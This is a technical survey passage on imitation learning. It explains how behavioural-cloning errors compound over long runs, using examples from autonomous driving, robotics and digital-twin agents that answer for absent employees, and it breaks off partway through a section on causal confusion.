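# Imitation-trained agents after the human demonstrator stops supervising

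## Copying a person and handing over control

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from records of another agent's actions. The agent is usually a person, such as a driver, pilot or office worker. While that person watches and corrects the program, they catch most of its mistakes. Mistakes are harder to catch once the person stops watching, because the program keeps choosing in their place and nobody compares its choices with theirs.

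*Meet DigitalMe* (2026) describes an agent that Microsoft's IT department already uses to answer colleagues in Teams chats and Outlook mail while an employee is presenting, asleep in another time zone or on leave. DigitalMe draws on the files and channels that the employee can open. A label at the top of each message tells readers that an agent wrote it, and the agent can flag questions that its sources do not cover so that the employee can follow up later. It handled 158 questions in one 60-minute session, and Microsoft says around 90% of its answers in early trials were satisfactory. If that rate held in the session, about 16 answers fell short. A satisfactory answer may also differ from what the employee would have written. Microsoft still plans to add matching of individual working styles, so for now DigitalMe is more a stand-in with access to the employee's files than a copy of the employee.

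MPA's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?*, a trade-magazine article, reports that Richard Skellett, chief analyst at the technology consultancy Bloor Research, used ChatGPT to capture his meetings, research, presentations and ways of reasoning through a problem, and built from them a text-based model called Digital Richard. Colleagues now rarely come to Skellett directly and ask the twin instead. Skellett says that he hardly ever disagrees with its choices, and also that it is "better than me". Both claims are his own, and his company promotes such twins. They are also in tension, since a twin better than Skellett must sometimes choose differently from him.

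### The basic terms, with a car as the example

Engineers developed most of the vocabulary while working on vehicles, long before anyone tried to copy an analyst. The *demonstrator* (usually called the "expert" in technical papers) is the person whom the program imitates, and the *copy* is the program trained to choose as that person would. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes the probability of action a in situation s as π(a | s), and the probabilities in any one situation add up to 1. A driver who brakes at seven out of ten amber lights has π(brake | amber) = 0.7. The *horizon*, T, is the number of consecutive decisions in one run, so a car that adjusts its steering ten times a second for a minute has a horizon of 600.

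*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest way to copy a demonstrator. Someone records the situations the demonstrator met and the action they took in each, and supervised learning then adjusts a policy to give those actions high probability. When the actions are discrete, the penalty for each recorded decision is −ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the demonstrator's action a in situation s. The penalty is about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, 0.7 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%. In *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, Bain and Sammut (2001) called early clones brittle and difficult to understand.

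The approach goes back to ALVINN, a small neural network that Pomerleau (1988) trained on simulated road images to steer a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau then replaced the simulated scenes with a live camera and a person at the wheel, and the network learned to steer on a road from about five minutes of that person's driving.

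Pomerleau also noticed a problem with this. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of steering back from the verge. When the network drives alone, it sometimes drifts towards the verge. It then receives a camera image unlike those in its training data, and its steering may be little better than a guess. *Covariate shift* is the difference between the situations in the training records and those the copy meets when it acts itself. Data and error rates are *on-policy* when they are based on situations that the copy itself has brought about.

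Pomerleau generated the missing situations artificially. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course, and a simple steering model calculated how the driver would have steered from each position. This works because the driver's response can be calculated from geometry. Most of the difficulty in copying a person is that no comparable formula exists for working out, for example, what an analyst on leave would have written to an angry client.

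### Three measurements that share the name "error"

A developer who calls a copy "99% accurate" could mean several things. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) provides notation to distinguish them. Here π* is the demonstrator's policy, π is the copy's policy, and ℓ(s, π) is the chance that the copy chooses differently from the demonstrator in situation s.

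- **Per-step error on the demonstrator's situations** is the average of ℓ over the situations that π* brings about. Behavioural cloning minimises this quantity, and a slice of the log held back from training is enough to estimate it.
- **Per-step error on the copy's own situations** is the average of the same ℓ over the situations that π brings about. To compute it, somebody has to know what the demonstrator would have done in places where the demonstrator never went.
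- **The difference between whole runs** drops the step-by-step comparison. Give every action in every situation a cost between 0 and 1, add up the expected costs over T decisions to get a total J, and take J(π) − J(π*).

A toy example shows how much a copy's error rate can rise once it controls the car. The car is either in the middle of the road or at the edge. The demonstrator always stays in the middle, so the copy has no training examples from the edge, though the demonstrator would steer back from there at once. In the middle, the copy steers wrongly on 1% of decisions and ends up at the edge. At the edge, it fails to steer back on 90% of decisions.

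The copy's error rate is 1% on the demonstrator's situations, but on a long drive it spends about one decision in eleven at the edge, and its error rate on its own situations is roughly 9%. (If x is the share of time spent at the edge, it settles where cars leave the edge as often as they reach it, so 0.10x = 0.01(1 − x).) The damage over a whole run depends on what lies beyond the edge line. If it is a strip of flat grass, the copy arrives with little worse than dirty tyres, but if it is a ditch, the first slip ends the drive. The chance of at least one slip in 100 decisions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The training log and the 1% error rate are the same in both cases. In the worst case, the extra damage over a run grows with the square of the number of decisions.

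Handover affects these measurements differently. Anyone can still recompute the error on the demonstrator's situations from the old recordings. An outsider can score whole runs if the task has a visible outcome, such as staying on the road. Measuring the error on the copy's own situations requires the demonstrator to judge new cases, which stops at handover.

### KL divergence

Counting mismatches is crude when people do not always make the same choice. If a driver brakes at seven in ten amber lights, a copy should do about the same, and observing it at one light is not enough to tell whether it does. *KL divergence* (named after Kullback and Leibler) directly compares the demonstrator's probabilities, P, with the copy's, Q. It is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all actions. It is zero when P and Q are equal and grows as they differ more.

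Take the amber light, with the demonstrator at 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for driving on. For a copy at 0.6 and 0.4 the sum is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.108 − 0.086 = 0.022.

For a copy that brakes half the time it is 0.236 − 0.153 = 0.082, nearly four times as far away. (Santana sets the same numbers as an exercise about a robot and an obstacle.)

KL divergence is especially sensitive to rare actions that the copy has dropped. Suppose a manager refuses one request in ten and the copy refuses one in a hundred. Both are most likely to grant a request, so comparing their top choices shows perfect agreement, but the KL divergence is 0.144. If the copy never refuses, the divergence is infinite. The order of the two distributions also matters. If the manager refuses one request in a hundred and the copy refuses one in ten, the divergence is only 0.071.

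Behavioural cloning trains the copy with the penalty −ln π(a | s). Averaged over the demonstrator's choices, this penalty equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the demonstrator. Cloning therefore pushes the divergence down in the demonstrator's situations, but it does not directly limit the divergence in situations that arise only when the copy acts.

### Copying a skill and copying an individual

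A copy of a skill succeeds if it does the task, and it may well outdo the person it learned from. ALVINN learned to steer a van from a human driver, but its steering can differ from the driver's as long as the van stays on the road. A copy of an individual must instead agree with that person, even when the person is wrong.

In *Work Agents*, a survey of agents that do office work, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) call these standards professional competence and personal fidelity. They imagine two analysts who read the same report and recommend different forecasts because they weigh uncertainty differently. Both forecasts may be professional, but a given analyst would have recommended only one of them. A twin faithful to an analyst will also repeat that analyst's mistakes. So Xu and colleagues want evaluators to compare the twin's decisions with those the person made from comparable information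 on held-out cases, and to report this agreement separately from the quality of the work.

A copy's quality score doesn't measure how often it agrees with the person it copies. If both get 80% of the same yes-or-no decisions right, they might agree on every case or on as few as 60% of them.

By this standard, DigitalMe's 90% measures skill. "Better than me" also praises skill, and if taken literally, it means the twin is not a faithful copy. In Bloor Research's promotional slides, *Digital Me* (2026), the company promises a twin "more consistent than you are on a bad day". Customers may want that, but bad days are part of how a person decides. A twin without them imitates an edited version of its owner, which nobody can question directly. Robotics has a milder form of the same problem. As Santana points out, human demonstrators hesitate and overshoot turns, so even a perfect imitation of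 the record can miss what the demonstrator meant to do.

The choice of standard also changes what an observer can check. Ross and colleagues note that an action can be scored simply by whether it disagrees with the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator always chooses the same way in the same situation, the copy's total score over a run of T steps then differs from the demonstrator's by T times the copy's error rate in the situations it encounters. A stranger can score a copied driver by the visible outcome of the driving, but a copy of a particular individual may have no outcome to score apart from that person's own judgement.

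### Forms of handover

Handover happens once the person has stopped both acting and checking, which need not stop at the same time. In the training method of Ross and colleagues, the demonstrator can start by making every decision and gradually pass control to the copy. Even after the copy has full control, the demonstrator continues to label the situations it reaches, so handover happens only when the labelling stops too.

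The mildest form of handover is a pause in supervision. An employee goes on leave, DigitalMe answers for them, and they can read and correct its answers when they return. MPA reports that one Bloor Research analyst's twin covered a maternity leave without a temporary hire. Months of unread answers are much harder to correct than a weekend's.

Under *sampled supervision* the copy acts all the time and the person looks at some of what it does. Skellett's remark that he hardly ever disagrees refers only to the choices he looks at. A random sample of choices would support an estimate for the whole, but a sample of whatever happened to reach him might not. DigitalMe's flags have a related weakness. They mark questions where the agent detects a gap in its sources, so they may miss a fluent wrong answer.

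*Permanent absence* comes through departure or death. Skellett argues that employers could keep renting the digital versions of employees who leave. A former employee who is willing can still say what they would have done, though they may have changed their mind since. A dead person cannot, yet Bloor Research's slides advertise a twin that the speaker's great-great-grandchildren will be able to talk to. After a death, agreement with the person can only mean agreement with surviving records or relatives' memories, and if these conflict, the person can't provide new evidence to settle the dispute.

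### How copy and person come apart

A copy that is good at handover can still diverge from its demonstrator later. Small errors can compound, because a wrong action leads to unfamiliar situations in which another wrong action is more likely. The copy may also rely on a cue that wasn't the reason for the demonstrator's actions. ALVINN, for example, learned to drive a poorly defined dirt road largely by the ditch on its right, and it swerved from side to side on the way back, when the ditch was on its left. A language model that plays a particular person can slide out of character over a long interaction, which is known as *persona drift*. The person's job or opinions can change after the copy's last data was collected. Further training can also unintentionally move the copy away from the person, particularly when the new material includes the copy's own output. DigitalMe already stores its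 answers for reuse, so a wrong answer can become a source for later ones.

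## How small copying errors grow with the length of a run

Suppose a copy makes the same choice as the demonstrator 99% of the time in situations the demonstrator encountered. Over T decisions in a row, one error can make the next more likely, which is called *compounding error*. Depending on the conditions, the copy's shortfall relative to the demonstrator may not grow with T at all, or it may grow exponentially, so we can predict little about a long run from the 99% figure alone.

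### The quadratic bound

The classical bound comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). If each decision carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the copy's per-step error is ε in situations the demonstrator encounters, then over a run of T decisions the copy's total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT².

The proof is mostly counting. Suppose the demonstrator always makes the same choice in the same situation, and two identical cars set off on the same road in the same traffic, one driven by the demonstrator and the other by the copy.

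1. Until the copy's first wrong choice, both cars are in the same place. Up to that moment, the error rate from the demonstrator's recordings applies to the copy as well.
2. Write ε_t for the chance of a wrong choice at step t in the demonstrator's situations. The first wrong choice falls on step t with probability at most ε_t.
3. After that, the recordings give no information about where the copy goes. Assume the worst, which is a full cost of 1 for each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps.
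4. The expected extra cost is at most the sum of ε_t × (T − t + 1) over all steps. No bracket exceeds T, and the ε_t add up to Tε, so the total is at most T × Tε = εT².

In the εT² bound, one factor of T is the number of steps at which the agent can make an error, and the other is the number of remaining steps that error can affect. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, the sum is εT(T + 1)/2, about half the bound. It reaches εT² only if the errors are concentrated at the start. The extra loss over a run also can't exceed T, so with ε = 0.01 the bound is only informative for runs shorter than 100 decisions.

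The ditch in the earlier driving example is a case where the worst does happen, because the first slip ends the drive. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write out the expected loss when the copy errs with probability ε at each step and never gets back on track:

εT + (1 − ε)ε(T − 1) + (1 − ε)²ε(T − 2) + … + (1 − ε)^(T−1)ε.

Each term is the chance that the first error falls on a given step, times the number of steps lost from there on. There is a quicker way to the same total. The copy has gone wrong by step k with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^k, and adding this up over all T steps gives, for ε = 0.01,

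expected steps lost = T − 99 × (1 − 0.99^T).

For T = 10, the copy loses 10 − 99 × 0.0956, or 0.53 steps. For T = 100, it loses 100 − 99 × 0.634, or 37.2 steps. For T = 1,000, it loses about 901 steps, or 90% of the run. If something repaired each error immediately, the copy would lose εT steps, which is 0.1, 1 and 10 for these three lengths. Lengthening the run from 10 to 100 steps therefore multiplies the loss by about 70 without repair, compared with 10 with repair.

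Mistakes can grow faster than the length of the run even when the copy sometimes recovers. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence from its own previous output. The formula they quote matches a chain of yes-or-no answers in which one slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip makes them right again. With a slip rate of ε = 0.01 per step, it gives an average of 0.52 mistakes in 10 steps and 28.7 in 100. Linear growth needs more reliable recovery. Ross and colleagues prove it for errors measured in situations the copy itself reaches, provided the demonstrator could always recover from one wrong action with little further loss (*recoverability*).

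### Limits that apply to every method

The quadratic bound takes ε as given. A developer can't learn from it how quickly ε falls with more recordings, or whether a better method than cloning would avoid the quadratic growth. Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which the extra cost does grow with T², but it concerns a learner that simply errs with probability ε. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavioural cloning matches the demonstrator perfectly on that example after a single recorded run.

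With n recorded runs of T steps in a world with |S| distinct situations, any method's worst-case loss is at least a constant times |S|T²/n. Plain cloning achieves that rate when the demonstrator is consistent.

The factor |S|/n comes from situations missing from the records. Suppose a situation occurs at a given step in a fraction p of runs. All n recordings miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the copy encounters it at that step without a recorded example with probability p(1 − p)^n. This product is at most about 0.37/n for any p. With 50 situations and 1,000 recorded runs, adding these probabilities gives at most about a 1.9% chance of being in an unrecorded situation at a given step. Putting an error rate of order |S|/n into the quadratic bound gives |S|T²/n.

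To show that no method can do better, Rajaraman and colleagues built worlds in which a wrong guess in an unrecorded situation has lasting consequences. In such a situation, the learner knows neither what the demonstrator would do nor where each action leads. Letting the learner query the demonstrator during the n runs doesn't improve the worst case, so the limit also applies to DAgger, the best-known method for collecting corrections. In such a world, runs ten times as long need a hundred times as many recordings to keep the total loss constant.

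Knowing where actions lead helps. Rajaraman and colleagues' method copies the recorded action where there is one and otherwise uses this knowledge to pick actions that keep the copy's mix of situations close to the demonstrator's. Its loss grows with run length T as T^(3/2) instead of T², and *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) establishes that 3/2 is the best possible exponent in this setting. A driving simulator can supply the necessary knowledge, but copying an office worker would require a model of how clients and colleagues react to each message, which is much harder to get.

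### Scoring whole runs instead of single decisions

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, in many cases, a copy trained only on recordings avoids the quadratic growth in error that these earlier results suggested. The classical argument multiplies ε by T to get the chance that a run contains an error, then by T again to account for the harm that error can do. Foster and colleagues avoid the first multiplication by estimating the chance of a bad run directly, which is possible because the training data consist of whole runs.

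A copy of the demonstrator that errs independently on 1% of decisions makes at least one error in 63% of 100-step runs. It would therefore contradict most of the demonstrator's recordings of that length, so training can reject it after a handful of recordings if a better candidate is available.

The number of candidate policies then determines how much data training needs. The *policy class*, Π, is the set of policies that training could return, and |Π| is their number. Suppose Π holds a million policies, all deterministic (they always choose the same way in the same situation), and one of them is the demonstrator's. A policy that departs from the demonstrator somewhere in a share ρ of runs agrees with all n recordings with probability (1 − ρ)^n, which is at most e^(−ρn). With n = 1,000 and ρ = 1.7%, the chance that any policy at least this bad agrees with all the recordings is at most 1,000,000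 × e^(−17), or about 4%. So with a probability of at least about 96%, any policy that agrees with all the recordings departs from the demonstrator in fewer than 1.7% of runs. This bound does not depend on the run length, T.

That argument requires a copy that matches every recorded decision, which real training rarely produces. Foster and colleagues' main result instead uses the logarithmic loss, the penalty −ln π(a | s) used in behavioural cloning. The penalties for a run sum to the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would make all of that run's decisions. Minimising them therefore fits the distribution of whole runs, even though the program processes only one decision at a time.

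Foster and colleagues measure the fit with the squared *Hellinger distance*, the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all outcomes. It is zero for equal distributions and at most 2. The distance between the driver who brakes at 70% of amber lights and the copy that brakes at 60% is (0.837 − 0.775)² + (0.548 − 0.632)², or 0.011. Unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when the copy never takes an action that the demonstrator sometimes takes. It is 0.103 for a manager who refuses one request in ten and a copy that never refuses.

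For whole runs, the distance is measured over complete sequences of situations and actions. It grows with run length T when the per-step error is fixed. If a copy errs on 1% of decisions in a deterministic environment, its squared distance from a consistent demonstrator is 0.098 at T = 10 and 0.79 at T = 100. That copy loses 37 steps in 100 if nothing corrects its errors. The new result limits the distance for copies produced by training. With n recorded runs, logarithmic-loss cloning keeps the squared distance below 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ, for any T.

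For a deterministic demonstrator, the extra cost is at most 4R times this distance, where R is the most a whole run can cost. The loss is therefore of order

R × log|Π| / n.

If only the final outcome counts, such as whether the agent arrives, R is 1 and the loss does not depend on the horizon T. If every decision can add up to 1 to the loss, R equals T and the loss grows linearly with T. Both cases assume that the copy applies the same rule at every step, as a neural network usually does. If it uses a separate rule for each step, log|Π| also grows with T, and the loss again grows with T². Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case is of this type, so their result is compatible with this one.

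Demonstrators who vary their choices are harder to copy. For them, Foster and colleagues' bound has a leading term of order √(σ² × log|Π| / n), where σ² measures how much variation in the demonstrator's choices changes the result of a run. Halving this term takes four times as many recordings, whereas halving the bound for a consistent demonstrator takes only twice as many. In the worst case, σ is as large as R. If every decision can also add to the loss, the number of recordings needed to keep the loss fixed again grows with T², and no method avoids this in general.

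The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Foster and colleagues varied the run length T from 50 to 500 in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure walks by moving its joints, and in Beamrider, an Atari game that rewards destroying enemies. They rescaled the rewards so that a demonstrator's run earned the same total reward at every length. For a given number of recorded runs, the copy's loss stayed roughly level in Walker2d and fell slightly in Beamrider, perhaps because longer runs contain more decisions to learn from.

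The loss rose with T in two other tasks, clearly when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order and slightly when a car had to steer around obstacles. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator's policy becoming more complex as the task gets longer, which makes log|Π| larger. As a rough measure of complexity, they used the size of the demonstrator network's weights. It grew much more in the bracket task than in the car task, which fits their explanation.

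### Where a person breaks the assumptions

Foster and colleagues' best guarantee requires that the policy class contain the demonstrator and that the demonstrator act consistently. They designed their experiments to meet both conditions. Each demonstrator was a neural network, the copy had the same architecture, and in Walker2d and Beamrider the demonstrator always took its average or most probable action.

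A person is unlikely to be in the policy class. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that demonstrators in practice often use richer representations than the learner. An analyst may decide on the basis of a phone call that no file records, and a copy that works from the files can't reproduce that dependence. Even the best policy in the class then has a leftover error, ε₀. If training simply counts mismatches, Foster and colleagues' bound becomes, up to a constant,

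R × T × (log|Π| / n + ε₀).

More recordings of the same type shrink the first term in the bracket but don't change ε₀. With ε₀ = 0.5%, T = 100 and a possible penalty of 1 per decision, the remaining term is 100 × 100 × 0.005, or 50 steps.

Logarithmic loss partly solves this problem. Foster and colleagues' guarantee remains independent of the run length T if some policy in the class is very close to the demonstrator over whole runs. This is harder to achieve for long runs because small mismatches at each step add up. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), the guarantee for logarithmic-loss training generally depends explicitly on T when the class does not contain the demonstrator.

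Experiments support the suspicion that a mismatch between the demonstrator and the policy class, the set of policies the copy can learn, matters more than a shortage of data. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied simulated walking tasks in which the copy sees only part of what its demonstrator sees. Cloning got much worse as the horizon grew, although Foster and colleagues had found little such effect in similar tasks where the policy class contained the demonstrator. *To Distill or Decide?* concludes that the mismatch may be the more fundamental source of horizon dependence. An agent trained to copy a particular person has this mismatch from the start, and a larger archive of emails may not remove it.

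People are also inconsistent. The slower bound applies to the driver who brakes at seven in ten amber lights, and would apply to an analyst whose forecasts vary from day to day. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues for training on the copy's own runs when the demonstrator's answers are noisy. Even the slower bound requires the demonstrator's choice probabilities to depend only on what the copy can see.

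### When actions are continuous

A steering angle can take any value within a range, so the copy will almost never choose exactly the demonstrator's angle. If the demonstrator steers at 3.00 degrees and the copy at 3.01, a count of mismatches treats this as a complete failure. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner given n exact samples of a reasonably smooth curve can get within about 1/n of it on average and still have a mismatch rate of 100%. The guarantees of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues depend on making mismatches rare, so they give no useful protection here. The size of each deviation matters instead, as does whether it shrinks or grows afterwards.

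Simchowitz and colleagues show that small copying errors can grow exponentially with the length of a run, even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. Their argument uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrator's recordings but need opposite corrections in states the recordings don't cover.

Let x and y be two deviations from the intended course, and let u and v be the corrections the controller applies to them.

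- **System A:** next x = 1.2x + 0.3y + u, and next y = −0.3x + 0.6y + v.
- **System B:** next x = −0.95x + 0.3y + u, and next y = 0.6y + v.

Without any correction, both systems return to zero. In A, x would grow on its own, but its interaction with y prevents this. Each system has its own demonstrator, who brings x to zero in a single step. A's demonstrator uses u = −1.2x − 0.3y and v = 0.3x, and B's uses u = 0.95x − 0.3y and v = 0.

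If every recording starts with x = 0, then x stays at zero, y shrinks by 40% per step, and both demonstrators apply u = −0.3y and v = 0. The recordings from A and B are therefore identical, however many there are.

The recordings don't determine how the copy responds when x is not zero. Near the recorded course, its correction has the form u = ax − 0.3y for some number a. The next x is then (1.2 + a)x in system A and (a − 0.95)x in system B. For x to shrink, a must lie between −2.2 and −0.2 in A, and between −0.05 and 1.95 in B. These ranges don't overlap, so x grows in at least one of the systems for any choice of a. The best compromise is a = −0.125, which makes x grow by 7.5% per step in both. At that rate, a deviation of 0.001 passes 1 after 96 steps. Making no corrections would be safe in both systems, but it would contradict the demonstrator in every recording where y is not zero.

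The full theorem adds a region where the demonstrator follows a curve that the copy can learn only approximately, which causes the first small deviation. For any training method that returns a smooth policy, with at most some random noise that doesn't depend on the situation, there is a stable system on which the expected loss is at least of order 1.05^T times the error achievable on the recordings, up to a ceiling. At T = 100, this factor is about 130. If the system may be unstable without control and has enough dimensions, the factor is 2^T, and no training method or type of policy avoids it.

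These worst-case results show that for every method there is some system on which it does badly, but they don't show that most robots are like that. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to a copy that chooses among a fixed set of words or decisions, where Simchowitz and colleagues accept that errors grow at most polynomially.

In their simulation of the hard system, the error on held-back recordings kept falling during training while performance in actual runs declined. A developer who watched only the held-back error would have kept training and made the copy worse. Random actions outperformed every learned policy because the system's own stability damped the noise. Foster and colleagues had found a milder problem in Walker2d. With the logarithmic loss, the score on held-back recordings tracked performance well, but with squared error, some copies with nearly the same score performed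 quite differently.

Better data can rule out exponential growth in errors. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when plain cloning is applied to a smooth demonstrator who keeps the system stable, errors compound only to a limited extent if the demonstrator's runs are spread out enough, with some recordings in every direction around the usual course. In the example, a few recordings with x slightly off zero would show how the demonstrator responds, which determines a. Pomerleau used shifted camera images for the same purpose.

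### Acting in chunks and practising with noise

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two practices that robot developers already used and that help limit the growth of copying errors.

With *action chunking*, the copy observes the situation, predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before it observes again. It can't react to deviations in between, but this helps in the example with systems A and B, where the damage came from the copy responding wrongly to x at every step. While the copy isn't responding, the system's stability shrinks the deviation. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the system is stable by itself and the chunks are long enough, the total error is at most a constant multiple of the error on the recordings, however long the run. The chunk length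 needed grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants, so fairly short chunks can suffice.

Predicting a long sequence of actions brings no such guarantee if the copy uses only the first one, so the copy has to carry out the whole chunk. Zhang and colleagues found that success rose sharply in a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool when the robot executed slightly longer chunks. Simple chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without constant feedback.

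For unstable systems, the demonstrations have to be collected differently. In *noise injection*, the demonstrator keeps control while the equipment adds small random disturbances to each action, and the recording stores the action the demonstrator intended. The copy then learns how the demonstrator gets back on course. Zhang and colleagues prove that for smooth systems, if half the runs are disturbed and half are left clean, the total error is at most of order T times the error on the recordings. On HalfCheetah, storing the disturbed action ruined performance, whereas storing the intended one brought it level with methods that repeatedly consult the demonstrator. The noise must be injected before handover, while the demonstrator is still there to respond to it.

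Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) dispute Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why chunking works in practice. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, they argue that it mainly makes up for poor memory. Many robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames, while human demonstrators act on what they did earlier, on plans and on other information that no camera records. Zeng and colleagues think demonstrators can't avoid using such information, even when they try.

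Zeng and colleagues changed the demonstrator and kept the rest of the training the same. Their copies saw two frames, predicted 15 actions and carried out a chunk of 1 to 15 of them before looking again. On four simulated tasks, copies of human demonstrators did best with chunks of intermediate length. When scripted demonstrators used only the current and previous frames, their copies did best, or nearly so, by looking again after every action. In a furniture-assembly task, Zeng and colleagues then gave the scripted demonstrator hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements, and longer chunks again had an advantage. In the typical failure, a copy keeps lining up a table leg until time runs out, because it can't tell from two frames how long it has been pausing or how often it has already lined up the leg.

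Zeng and colleagues also tested directly for compounding error on the furniture task. With 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained to copy the scripted, memoryless demonstrator did best with chunks of four actions, as Zhang and colleagues' account would predict. Going from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations changed the best chunk length only slightly, and three rounds of human corrections also made little difference. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Zhang and colleagues' tool-hanging result reflects a small training set, or a demonstrator that succeeded only about 70% of the time and whose failures were missing from the data.

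Longer memory removed most of the need for chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations from the scripted demonstrator with hidden habits, copies that saw 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in 93.2% of trials, slightly more than the 90.6% for the best two-frame copy. With only 200 of these demonstrations, the long-memory copies still did poorly when they looked again after very few actions. Two physical tasks, dispensing a single pill and sliding a paper slip into a small bag, showed the same shift towards shorter chunks, though with only 20 trials per setting.

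Zhang and colleagues' theorem still holds because it covers stable systems and demonstrators whose actions depend only on the current state. But Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that once a developer has a few hundred demonstrations, the larger problem in copying a person is that the person acts on memories the copy can't access. If the copy has a short memory, its policy class doesn't contain the person's policy. A longer memory brings the class closer to containing it, but also gives the copy access to its own past actions, which it may mistakenly rely on.

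### Growth laws and their conditions

The laws below are directly comparable only if they hold the same quantity fixed. "Recordings" means the number of recorded runs is fixed, and "recording error" means the total error on the demonstrator's data is fixed.

| Growth of total loss with T | Held fixed | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Per-step error on the copy's own situations | The demonstrator could recover cheaply from any single error | Ross and colleagues |
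| Up to T² | Per-step error on the demonstrator's situations | Errors may go unrepaired | Ross and Bagnell |
| T² | Recordings | Worst case for any method; finite list of situations, unknown dynamics | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| T^(3/2) | Recordings | The same, but with known dynamics | *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* |
| None, or T if every decision can add cost | Recordings | Consistent demonstrator inside the policy class; one rule for all steps | Foster and colleagues |
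| At least 1.05^T, up to a ceiling | Recordings | Worst case for smooth, simple copies; continuous actions, stable but unknown system, narrow data | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| At least 2^T, up to a ceiling | Recordings | Worst case for any copy; continuous actions, system unstable without control | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| None | Recording error | Continuous actions, stable system, long enough chunks | Zhang and colleagues |
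| At most T | Recording error | Continuous actions, smooth system that the demonstrator keeps stable, noise in half the recorded runs | Zhang and colleagues |

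## When the copy's own past actions mislead it

A copy with a longer memory can see past actions. In the recordings, these are the demonstrator's, and they often predict the next action very well. After handover, they are the copy's own, including its mistakes. A copy that has learned to rely on past actions can score almost perfectly on the recordings and still fail when it acts.

### Causal confusion and the copycat problem

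*Causal confusion* occurs when a copy responds to something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of to its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Two copies learn from the same drives, but only one sees the dashboard. In the recordings the light is on during almost all braking, so the copy that sees it can fit the data with the rule "brake if the light is on". On the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so this copy never starts braking for a pedestrian. The copy that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake in response to pedestrians, and it drives well.

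One sign that a copy is being misled by its past actions is that it performs worse when given extra information. De Haan and colleagues showed this in Atari games by printing the previous action on the screen. Across their tasks, copies that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as copies that didn't, or failed completely. In Pong, the copies that saw it predicted held-back recordings better but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment in the video game GTA V, where a copy that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better than one that didn't, but covered about half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions.

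Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that the misleading input is very often the previous action, and call this the *copycat problem*. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 60 decisions and then drives for 60. The rule "repeat the previous action" matches 119 of the 120 decisions, but a copy that follows it will never leave the light. Wen and colleagues name two conditions for the problem: the demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated, and the copy can work out the last action from what it sees. Two consecutive camera frames can be enough to work it out.

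To test whether the copy relied on its own past actions, researchers trained a separate network to predict each action of a simulated robot from the previous nine. The copy's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's in all six tasks. For HalfCheetah, the running robot, the prediction error was more than two thirds lower for the copy than for the demonstrator, and some copies never started moving.

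Hiding the past from the copy would also remove information it needs. Wen and colleagues penalise the network for retaining information about the previous action that the next action doesn't also contain, which requires only the recordings. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can ignore any subset of its inputs. They then choose the subset by asking the demonstrator about situations where the candidates disagree, or by running the candidates and comparing their rewards, though a copy of an individual may have no such reward. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) requires neither rewards nor further answers from the demonstrator, but it does require control over the state in which each run starts, which is easy for a simulated pole on a cart but hard for an office.

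### A rival explanation and its three regimes

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal explanation. They point out that the copy in de Haan and colleagues' experiments sees everything that influences the demonstrator. Unlimited recordings covering every situation would include some in which the light is on but the driver isn't braking, and plain cloning would learn the right rule from them if the policy class contained it.

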